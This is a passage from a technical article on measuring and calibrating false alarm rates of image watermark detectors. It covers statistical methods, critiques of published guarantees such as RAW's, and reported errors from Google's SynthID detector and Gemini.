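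Tuning the detector on the calibration images also breaks the assumption. If an operator tries a thousand keys and keeps the one with the lowest scores on those images, new images will tend to score higher. Fitting a whitening step to the same images can cause a similar problem, so the operator needs separate images for development and calibration.

Copies in the calibration set are a less obvious problem. A hundred crops of each of 10,000 photographs give a million scores from only 10,000 independent sources. If one photograph triggers a false alarm, many of its crops may too, while the other 9,999 photographs provide no information about that kind of image. An attacker who adjusts an image to raise its score also violates exchangeability, however large the calibration set.

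When the operator knows how the populations differ, weighting the calibration images can restore validity. If screenshots make up 1% of the calibration set but half of all uploads, each screenshot gets a weight of 50 and each other image a weight of about 0.5. A few heavily weighted images then determine the threshold, which makes the effective sample much smaller. By a standard measure, 10,000 calibration images weighted this way are equivalent to about 400 unweighted ones. The correction also assumes that screenshots in the calibration set resemble those that people upload.

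Even with a perfectly matched sample, the guarantee covers only the average false alarm rate over the population, so all the false alarms could still fall on one kind of image. Delbianco and colleagues address this by calibrating separately within groups, which for images could be photographs, screenshots and logos. The operator must define the groups in advance, because picking a favourable group after seeing an image's score invalidates the p-value. Each group also needs its own sample, so ten groups, each with a target of one in a million, need at least ten million images in total.

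### How many images a test needs

Checking a threshold takes a fresh set of images, because the ones that set the threshold will meet the target almost by construction. If the true false alarm rate is $P$, the chance of seeing no false alarm among $n$ independent images is $(1-P)^n$. A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% for each end, so after a clean test its upper limit is the value of $P$ that solves

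$$(1-P)^n=0.025.$$

For small $P$, this gives $P\approx3.69/n$. The limit falls below 1 in 1,000 after 3,688 images and below 1 in a million after about 3.7 million. Kazempourradi and colleagues gave the figure of 3,688 in their benchmark.

| Target rate | Calibration images needed for a conformal p-value this low | Fresh images without a false alarm needed to bring the upper limit below the target |
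|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3,688 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3.7 million |

A detector that exactly meets its target will nearly always fail the test in the last column. If its true rate is one in a million, the chance of no false alarms among 3.7 million images is only 2.5%. The detector would need a true rate of about one in 35 million to have a 90% chance of passing. A larger test could allow a few false alarms and pass a detector that only just meets its target more often.

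Tests with one million images are more common. The table shows what each result would establish and how likely that result would be under two possible true rates.

| False alarms among one million images | 95% interval for the rate, per million | Chance if the true rate is 1 in a million | Chance if the true rate is 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 37% | 15% |
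| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 6% | 22% |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 1.5% | 17% |

A test on a million unmarked images can reveal a false alarm rate far above one in a million, but it cannot confirm that the rate is one in a million or less, because even zero false alarms would be consistent with a rate more than three times higher. Four or more false alarms would be good evidence that the rate exceeds one in a million. A detector with a true rate of 10 in a million would produce that many 99% of the time, but one with a true rate of 2 in a million would do so only 14% of the time. The million-image tests of whitened decoders could therefore rule out large errors at the one-in-a-million threshold but not small ones.

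### Thresholds set on 100 images

Many experiments use far smaller samples. In October 2026, *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* reported what happened when it set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on only 100 unmarked images, then applied them to 500 more. The rates are averages over unedited images and seven kinds of distortion, such as blurring and compression:

| Scheme | False alarm rate on the 500 further images |
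|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 1.7% |
| ZoDiac, which fits marked starting noise to an existing image | 2.0% |
| HSTR, a Fourier-pattern scheme by Lee and Cho | 2.7% |
| HSQR, another Fourier-pattern scheme by Lee and Cho | 2.8% |
| Pseudorandom-code watermark | 3.4% |

Including the 100 calibration images lowers the rates slightly, to between 1.6% and 3.0%, because those images had set the thresholds.

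The five watermarks exceed their nominal false alarm rate mostly because of the quantile rule used to set the threshold. The software interpolates between neighbouring scores, and with 100 images it places the threshold just above the second-highest score. A further image exceeds that score with probability 2/101, so the expected false alarm rate is about 2% for any watermark. The five rates in the table average about 2.5%. Using the highest score as the threshold would have lowered the expected rate to 1/101, just under 1%.

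Sampling error can easily account for the remaining differences. When the threshold is the second-highest of 100 scores, the true rate follows a beta distribution and falls between 0.24% and 5.4% in 95% of calibration sets. It exceeds 3.4% in about one set in seven. The averages in the table should vary somewhat less, since each covers eight conditions, but those conditions reuse the same source images and so are not independent.

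A larger calibration set helps separate sampling error from a fault in the scheme, because only sampling error shrinks as the set grows. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* divided its 600 images into six groups, set each threshold on five groups and tested it on the sixth. The schemes' average false alarm rates fell between 0.8% and 1.2%. The original thresholds had therefore been too low, and the results show no sign of a fault in the watermarks.

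The 3.4% also does not contradict the bound that Gunn and colleagues proved for their pseudorandom-code watermark. Their bound applies to the threshold that their detector calculates for each image, and the benchmark replaced that threshold with a quantile.

The benchmark also sets thresholds by quantile for T2SMark and TAG-WM, and for these two it pairs each image with 100 keys. Their false alarm rates on the further images were 1.0% and 0.8%, presumably because the extra scores made the quantiles more stable. Rates for individual keys ranged from 0% to 2.83%, but much of this variation is noise, since each key's rate comes from 600 images and about six false alarms. The variation between keys was no larger than chance would explain for T2SMark, but it was larger for TAG-WM in four of eight conditions. In the worst of these, after subtracting the expected noise, the keys' true rates would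 have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around an average of 0.76%. A single threshold for all keys would then be too low for some of them.

A threshold set by formula still needs to be checked by measurement, as with Gaussian Shading, the paper's eighth scheme. The benchmark uses the binomial formula to set the threshold at 147 matches out of 256, which fair bits reach 1.03% of the time, but it has no measured false alarm rate to compare with that figure.

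Correcting the thresholds by calibrating on all 600 images had little effect on the paper's main results, changing the average detection rates by at most 4.2 percentage points at the main editing settings. A more important gap is that all the unmarked images were originals or simple distortions of them. The benchmark did not measure false alarms on unmarked images processed by the AI editors, although such images would reach a detector in the setting the paper studies.

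### Extrapolating the tail

Calibrating on millions of images is especially compute-intensive for a seed-based watermark, because the detector must invert each one. *ShapeMark*, a watermark from 2026, is meant to reach a false alarm rate of one in a million with only 10,000 unmarked images. It hides its message in the arrangement of blocks of noise values, and its score measures how much better the expected arrangement fits the recovered noise than any alternative does.

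Qian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeMark*, first pick a high cutoff $u$, somewhere between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the unmarked scores. This leaves 100 to 500 scores above the cutoff. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these scores exceed $u$, then extend the fitted curve:

$$\Pr(S>s)\approx\hat p_u\Big(1+\xi\,\frac{s-u}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\hat p_u$ is the share of images above the cutoff, $\beta$ sets the scale of the tail, and $\xi$ sets its shape. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ means scores cannot exceed some maximum. Setting the right-hand side to one in a million and solving for $s$ gives a threshold of 0.005542.

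A classical theorem supports this choice of curve. For most standard distributions, the excess over a high enough cutoff approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. The theorem does not establish that the 95th or 99th percentile is high enough. It also describes a limit, whereas here the curve must be accurate at a probability a hundred times smaller than 1 in 10,000, the frequency of the rarest event in the sample.

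Small errors in $\xi$ have large effects this far into the tail. Suppose that 100 scores exceed the cutoff and the fit gives $\xi=0$, with a standard error of about 0.1. If the true value is 0.1, a threshold set for a false alarm rate of one in a million actually gives about 15 in a million. If the true value is 0.2, it gives about 54 in a million. A lower cutoff makes the estimate more precise by including more scores, but more of them come from ordinary images and provide little information about the extreme tail.

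The more serious risk is images that do not follow the fitted curve, such as the one in 100,000 in an earlier example that always matched the key. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such image. The curve would then describe all the other images correctly but leave out most of the false alarms.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on the fitted tail. They use the threshold to compare detection rates consistently, and they recommend using more unmarked images, or checking the fit on a larger separate set, before deploying a detector at such low false alarm rates. They also describe the score in two ways. The formula compares the expected arrangement with its best competitor, but the pseudocode compares the two best-fitting arrangements, whether or not either is the expected one. These scores have different null distributions, so the published threshold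 can be right for only one of them.

### Simulating rare events

The simulation method that Furon and colleagues devised for Broken Arrows reaches the tail differently. Instead of extending a curve, it generates more and more extreme feature vectors from an assumed distribution. It relies on writing a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For rising cutoffs $\tau_1<\tau_2<\dots<\tau_N=\tau$,

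$$\Pr(S>\tau)=\Pr(S>\tau_1)\prod_{j=2}^{N}\Pr(S>\tau_j\mid S>\tau_{j-1}).$$

If each factor is one half, it takes about 20 factors to reach one in a million and 40 to reach one in a trillion. A target a million times rarer therefore takes twice as many trials, whereas counting false alarms would take a million times as many. With 2,000 vectors per round, Furon and colleagues estimate the order of magnitude of a probability near $5\times10^{-11}$ from about 68,000 trials. Their variance formula gives a typical error of about 13%.

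The difficult step is producing new vectors above the current cutoff without distorting the distribution. For Gaussian features, the program mixes a surviving vector $x$ with fresh Gaussian noise $z$:

$$y=\frac{x+\mu z}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}.$$

The denominator keeps the variance at one, so $y$ follows the same distribution as $x$. The program keeps $y$ if its score is above the cutoff and otherwise keeps $x$.

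In a test with 20 features, Furon and colleagues found that $\mu=0.2$ worked well. Above about 0.5, nearly every new vector in the later rounds fell below the cutoff, so the program was left with copies of the same few vectors. At 0.01, the new vectors barely differed from the old ones, and the program explored little beyond its initial sample. Both failures produced badly wrong estimates. The revised program starts with $\mu=1$ and reduces it whenever more than 70% of the changes fail. When the method works, it slightly overestimates the probability on average, which is the safer direction for a false alarm rate.

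This precision applies only to the simulation, and the assumed distribution may still match real images poorly. Rare-event simulation can explore the tail in detail, but it assumes the distribution of the features. Tail extrapolation also requires an assumption, about the shape of the tail, but it starts from real images.

Furon and colleagues hoped to remove the assumption by applying the method directly to images. Diffusion models now offer a way to do this for generated images, because their starting noise is Gaussian by design. The program could change the noise with the same mixing step, generate an unmarked image from it, and score that image with the real detector. Generating 68,000 images is practical, but the estimate would cover only one generator and one choice of prompts, and it would not apply to photographs.

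### Which error RAW bounds

*RAW* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims a stronger result, with provable control of the false positive rate even when an attacker alters the image. The system learns one pattern to add to the pixels and another to add to the image's Fourier transform, and is trained jointly with a classifier that gives marked images a high score. Xian and colleagues contrast their guarantee with formulas that assume fair, independent bits, and list Stable Signature and Tree-Ring as having no comparable guarantee.

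However, their null hypothesis is that the image *does* carry the watermark. They calibrate on marked images and set the threshold near the bottom of those scores. Their Theorem 3.6 then bounds the probability that the detector reports "unwatermarked" for a marked image, which is usually called a missed mark, not a false alarm. A detector that flagged every image as watermarked would never miss a mark, so it would satisfy the theorem even though its false alarm rate would be 100%.

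RAW's abstract describes the error as misclassifying a watermarked image. Comparing RAW with other schemes is still misleading, because their formulas for fair bits apply to unmarked images, and RAW has no theorem bounding how often it flags those.

The proof combines a quantile with randomized smoothing. The smoothed detector averages the classifier's score over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies the inverse of the normal distribution function. After this step, changing the image by a distance $\gamma$ can change the score by at most $\gamma/\sigma$. If an attacker pushes a marked image below the threshold $\tau$, its original score must therefore have been below $\tau+\gamma/\sigma$. Let $\hat F(s)$ be the share of marked calibration images that score at most $s$. The threshold must satisfy

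$$\hat F\Big(\tau+\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\Big)=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The square root allows for sampling error, and $\delta$ is the chance that the calibration set is so unrepresentative that the bound fails. An earlier version, by Xian, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024), has a minus sign in front of $\gamma/\sigma$, which sets the threshold too high for the proof to work. The published version corrects the sign.

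Even as a bound on missed marks, the guarantee is weak in the reported experiments. They limit the attacker's change to a length of 0.001, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one step in one colour value of one pixel, has length 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no change to an 8-bit file.

Sample size is another problem. The theorem applies only if $\alpha$ exceeds the square root, so 95% confidence at $\alpha=0.5\%$ requires about 74,000 marked calibration images. The paper describes 500 training images and 1,000 test images for each dataset, yet the earlier version reports error rates of 0.42% for a bound of 0.5% and 4.3% for a bound of 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the sampling allowance alone would lower the 5% target to 0.7%. An observed rate of 4.3% suggests that the experiment omitted the allowance or used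 far more images than the paper describes.

The paper also uses the same notation for the marked images that train the classifier and those that set the threshold. The proof requires separate images, because a classifier tends to score its own training images more favourably than new ones. When there are too few images for the theorem, the published algorithm sets the threshold to the *highest* score among the marked images. This would make the detector miss nearly every mark, the error that the theorem is supposed to limit.

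Delbianco and colleagues keep false alarms and missed watermarks separate by computing two p-values, one from unmarked samples and one from marked samples. Their detector reports a watermark if the score is unusually high for unmarked samples and not unusually low for marked ones. It reports no watermark if the score is unusually low for marked samples and not unusually high for unmarked ones. Any other result is inconclusive. The operator sets a separate limit for each type of error.

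RAW's argument could be turned around in the same spirit. With $\hat F_0$ for the scores of unmarked images, a threshold that satisfies

$$1-\hat F_0\Big(\tau-\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\Big)=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

would bound ordinary false alarms, including those on unmarked images that somebody had altered by up to $\gamma$. But the square root is the same allowance that proved too coarse for checking whitened decoders at low rates. For a target of one in a million with 95% confidence, it would require more than 1.8 trillion unmarked images. The exact calculation for the highest calibration score needs only about three million, and it would work with the smoothed scores too.

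## Observation: false alarms reported from deployed detectors

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 7, 2026, so anyone can now upload a photograph they took themselves and see whether the detector flags it. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the website, which accepts images, video and audio, as a way to identify content made with Google's AI or with tools from its industry partners. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the detector recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, and a mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

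Kitson (2026) notes in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* that media professionals had received an early version of the detector the year before. Most other people reached it through Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google says it receives a million verification requests a day, according to *Real or AI?*, BriefTea's summary of a TechCrunch report.

### How Google sets the threshold

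SynthID's decoder has a separate output for detection. After training, Gowal and colleagues calibrate the threshold on that output to a target false alarm rate. They avoid the binomial formula because decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips. For very low rates, they use large collections of images rather than simulating from an assumed distribution.

The proofs based on random keys do not cover this score either, because a trained network computes it directly from the image without comparing anything to a randomly drawn key. Google therefore has to measure the false alarm rate. A test that compares the payload with a random expected string could have such a guarantee, but it found fewer marks when Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, with every edit at its harshest setting. The detection score found 99.7% of marked images, and payload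 matching found just under 99%. For combinations of edits, the figures were 98% and 92%.

These results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. The 0.1% false alarm rate is an average over 30 kinds of edit, so the rate for one kind could be 3% if the others had no false alarms. Gowal and colleagues chose this setting to compare watermarks. They write that they care most about rates far below 1%, but their main text gives no false alarm rate for the detector that Google runs.

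Gowal and colleagues favour conformal p-values for decisions in live use. They compute one p-value from unmarked calibration images and another from marked ones, much as Delbianco and colleagues do for text, and the software can abstain when the evidence is unclear. The calibration set may include several edited versions of the same image. This doubles the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$, although Gowal and colleagues have never seen the guarantee weaken in practice.

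Google can also recalibrate the detector without retraining the network. Suppose the target is one false alarm in a million and the calibration set has a million images. The detector then flags only images that score higher than every image in the set, so adding one disputed photograph that scores higher than the rest would raise the threshold to its score. Similar photographs would be less likely to cause false alarms, but the detector would miss more watermarked images.

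Google must keep detecting older versions of the watermark, because marked images stay in circulation after it changes the embedding software. If each version needs its own test, each test must have a lower false alarm rate to keep the overall rate within its limit. Gowal and colleagues also suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked, for security reasons. This prevents false alarms on such images only if the detector skips them too.

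### Contradictory answers from Gemini

A wrong answer from Gemini about an image is not necessarily a false alarm by the watermark detector, because the chatbot that passes on the detector's result can also make the error. Gizmodo quotes Google's explanation that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to answer.

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three conflicting answers about one image in January 2026. The homeland security secretary had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with her crying. The Intercept uploaded both pictures and a cropped, re-encoded copy of the White House version. Gemini's answer cited SynthID and attributed the White House picture and its copy to Google's AI, but described the secretary's picture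 as apparently the original.

After publishing a story based on this result, The Intercept asked again. The second answer did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture an authentic photograph. Less than an hour later, a third answer cited SynthID again, this time with the result that Google's AI had not made the image.

The second answer looks like a chatbot error, since it did not mention the detector and described a crying woman as stoic. Even the first answer went beyond what a watermark can reveal by stating that somebody had used AI to alter the subject's appearance. Gemini presumably inferred this by comparing the pictures.

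The reversal between the first and third answers is harder to explain. The Intercept could not tell whether the detector had raised a false alarm in the first test or missed a real mark later. Gemini may also have misreported the detector's result. The White House did not dispute that the image was doctored, but that doesn't show whether the file carried Google's mark, because another company's software could have made the change. Google could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain it. The raw detection scores would have helped show which explanation was right, and The Intercept gave Google the files and a description of its prompt so that the company could search its logs.

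A detector would normally give the same file the same score each time, but the score can differ between computers. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some watermark bits changed between x86 and ARM, two common types of processor, because the software converted colours differently. An image very close to the threshold could therefore trigger a detector on one machine and not on another. Nobody has shown that this happened with SynthID.

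In July 2026, the fact-checking website Lead Stories ran a test that was more informative because it knew where its files came from. In *Warning*, Schenk describes four chats with Gemini. The team had taken a photograph and a video of a person, and used Gemini to generate a picture and a video of a robot. In each chat, they uploaded one file and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a file of the opposite kind and asked again.

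In all four chats, Gemini gave the same answer for the second file as for the first. It reported a watermark in the real file when the generated one came first, and missed the watermark in the generated file when the real one came first. Several colleagues reproduced the pattern with other files.

The same real files received correct verdicts when they were checked first, so the detector's threshold was not the cause. Schenk suspected a fault in the connection between the detector and the chatbot. Google announced a worldwide fix on July 16, and further tests by Lead Stories appeared to confirm that the fix worked.

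Even a perfect detector could not have prevented these errors while the fault lasted. If 10% of chats had started with a marked file, about 10% of the unmarked files uploaded later in a chat would have received a false verdict. An operator therefore has to test the complete service as well as the detector.

The Lead Stories fault does not readily explain what The Intercept saw. In The Intercept's first test, Gemini gave different verdicts for files in the same chat. Repeating an earlier positive verdict also would not have produced a reversal.

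### Five images posted by politicians

The public website removes the chatbot as a source of error. Two weeks after the website opened, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The update suggests that Google found something to correct, but it doesn't establish that all five images were unmarked. Google could have changed the results by raising the threshold, replacing the decoder, fixing a fault in the website or no longer reporting minor edits. Each of these would point to a different cause.

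Some of the images may have carried a real mark. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that the check covers images edited with Google's AI as well as images generated by it. The European Broadcasting Union's guide to detection tools describes SynthID as a mark on content "generated or altered" with Google's programs. A news report carried by techyes adds that Google extended the watermark to photographs altered with Magic Editor, an editing tool on its phones, although some edits may be too small to be watermarked.

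A photographer and several staff members may handle a politician's photograph before it appears online. One of them could have used an AI tool to remove a passer-by from the background without telling the person who posted it. The detector would then be correct that the image carries a mark, so this would not count as a false alarm under the definition used here, even though the photographed event took place. Simons's statement that a mark almost guarantees AI generation does not account for this possibility.

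Someone can also deliberately put a watermark on a genuine photograph. Gowal and colleagues list forgery among the main threats, because it can attribute an incriminating image to the wrong source. Someone might also discredit a real photograph just by making a tiny AI edit and reposting it. This seems less likely for Full Fact's five images, since the politicians had shared them themselves.

The original camera file can help distinguish these explanations. If the detector flags the posted copy but not the original, editing probably added the mark, although compression could also have raised an unmarked image's score above the threshold. If it flags both, a false alarm is more likely, unless the phone's camera software had already applied an AI edit.

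Google may also be able to check images against a database of fingerprints, short numerical summaries that Gowal and colleagues describe storing for each generated image. To protect against forgery, the detector could require both the right watermark payload and a matching fingerprint. The fingerprint requirement would also prevent many accidental false alarms, because an ordinary photograph is unlikely to match a stored AI image. However, storage costs and the risk of false matches grow with the database, so the operator may have to delete old fingerprints. Watermarked images whose fingerprints had been deleted would then fail the check.

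Uncertainty about individual flags matters because fact-checkers use SynthID as evidence. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), published a month before its investigation, cited a SynthID mark as showing that OpenAI's tools had generated a picture of the British home secretary. A false alarm there could lead a careful organization to call a real photograph fake.

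### From disputed flags to a false alarm rate

Full Fact's five cases establish that people dispute the detector's verdicts, but a rate also requires the number of unmarked images tested. Suppose that all five flags were false alarms and that the images came from a random sample. The rate would depend heavily on the size of that sample:

| Unmarked images tested | Estimated false alarm rate | 95% interval |
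|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 3.3% to 22% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 to 2.3 in 1,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in a million | 0.3 to 2.3 in a million |

A single confirmed false alarm can still be informative if the test was small and planned in advance. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 1,000 unmarked images has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing any false alarm. The same result means much less if many people tried the detector and only those with surprising results reported them. A detector that checks a million unmarked images a day would produce about one false alarm a day on average, even at that rate.

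Dividing the number of published false alarms by the number of detection requests would not give a reliable false alarm rate. People are more likely to report a flag on a photograph they know to be real than a correct result. Other false alarms go unreported because nobody can confirm where the image came from. The files people check also differ from ordinary uploads, since many are already under suspicion.

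A useful outside test would fix the list of images beforehand, include only photographs with a known history, and report every result. It would also need separate samples of screenshots, graphics and heavily compressed copies. Such a test is difficult to run on Google's website, which bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

Testing a detector by uploading files by hand is practical only for fairly high false alarm rates. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,688 unmarked images without a false alarm, as calculated earlier. At one upload a minute, that is about 61 hours. The equivalent test for a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would take seven years of nonstop uploading.

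Restricting queries helps security, because an attacker can use repeated answers to learn how to forge or remove a mark. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the query rate as one defence. Google could run the large test itself and publish the results, or give selected researchers enough access to do so.

Testing whether the update fixed a wider problem would require a new sample of similar photographs, because Google may have used the original five to choose a new threshold.

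### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no limit on false alarms from watermark detectors. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act names no technique and sets no performance threshold.

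The word "reliable" in Article 50(2) could reasonably cover false alarms, but the article sets no maximum rate, so a photographer whose genuine picture triggers a detector cannot point to a limit that the company has exceeded. C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files, allows watermarks for recovering a lost record but also sets no performance threshold for them.

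The marking duty began to apply on August 2, 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed the duty to December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market.
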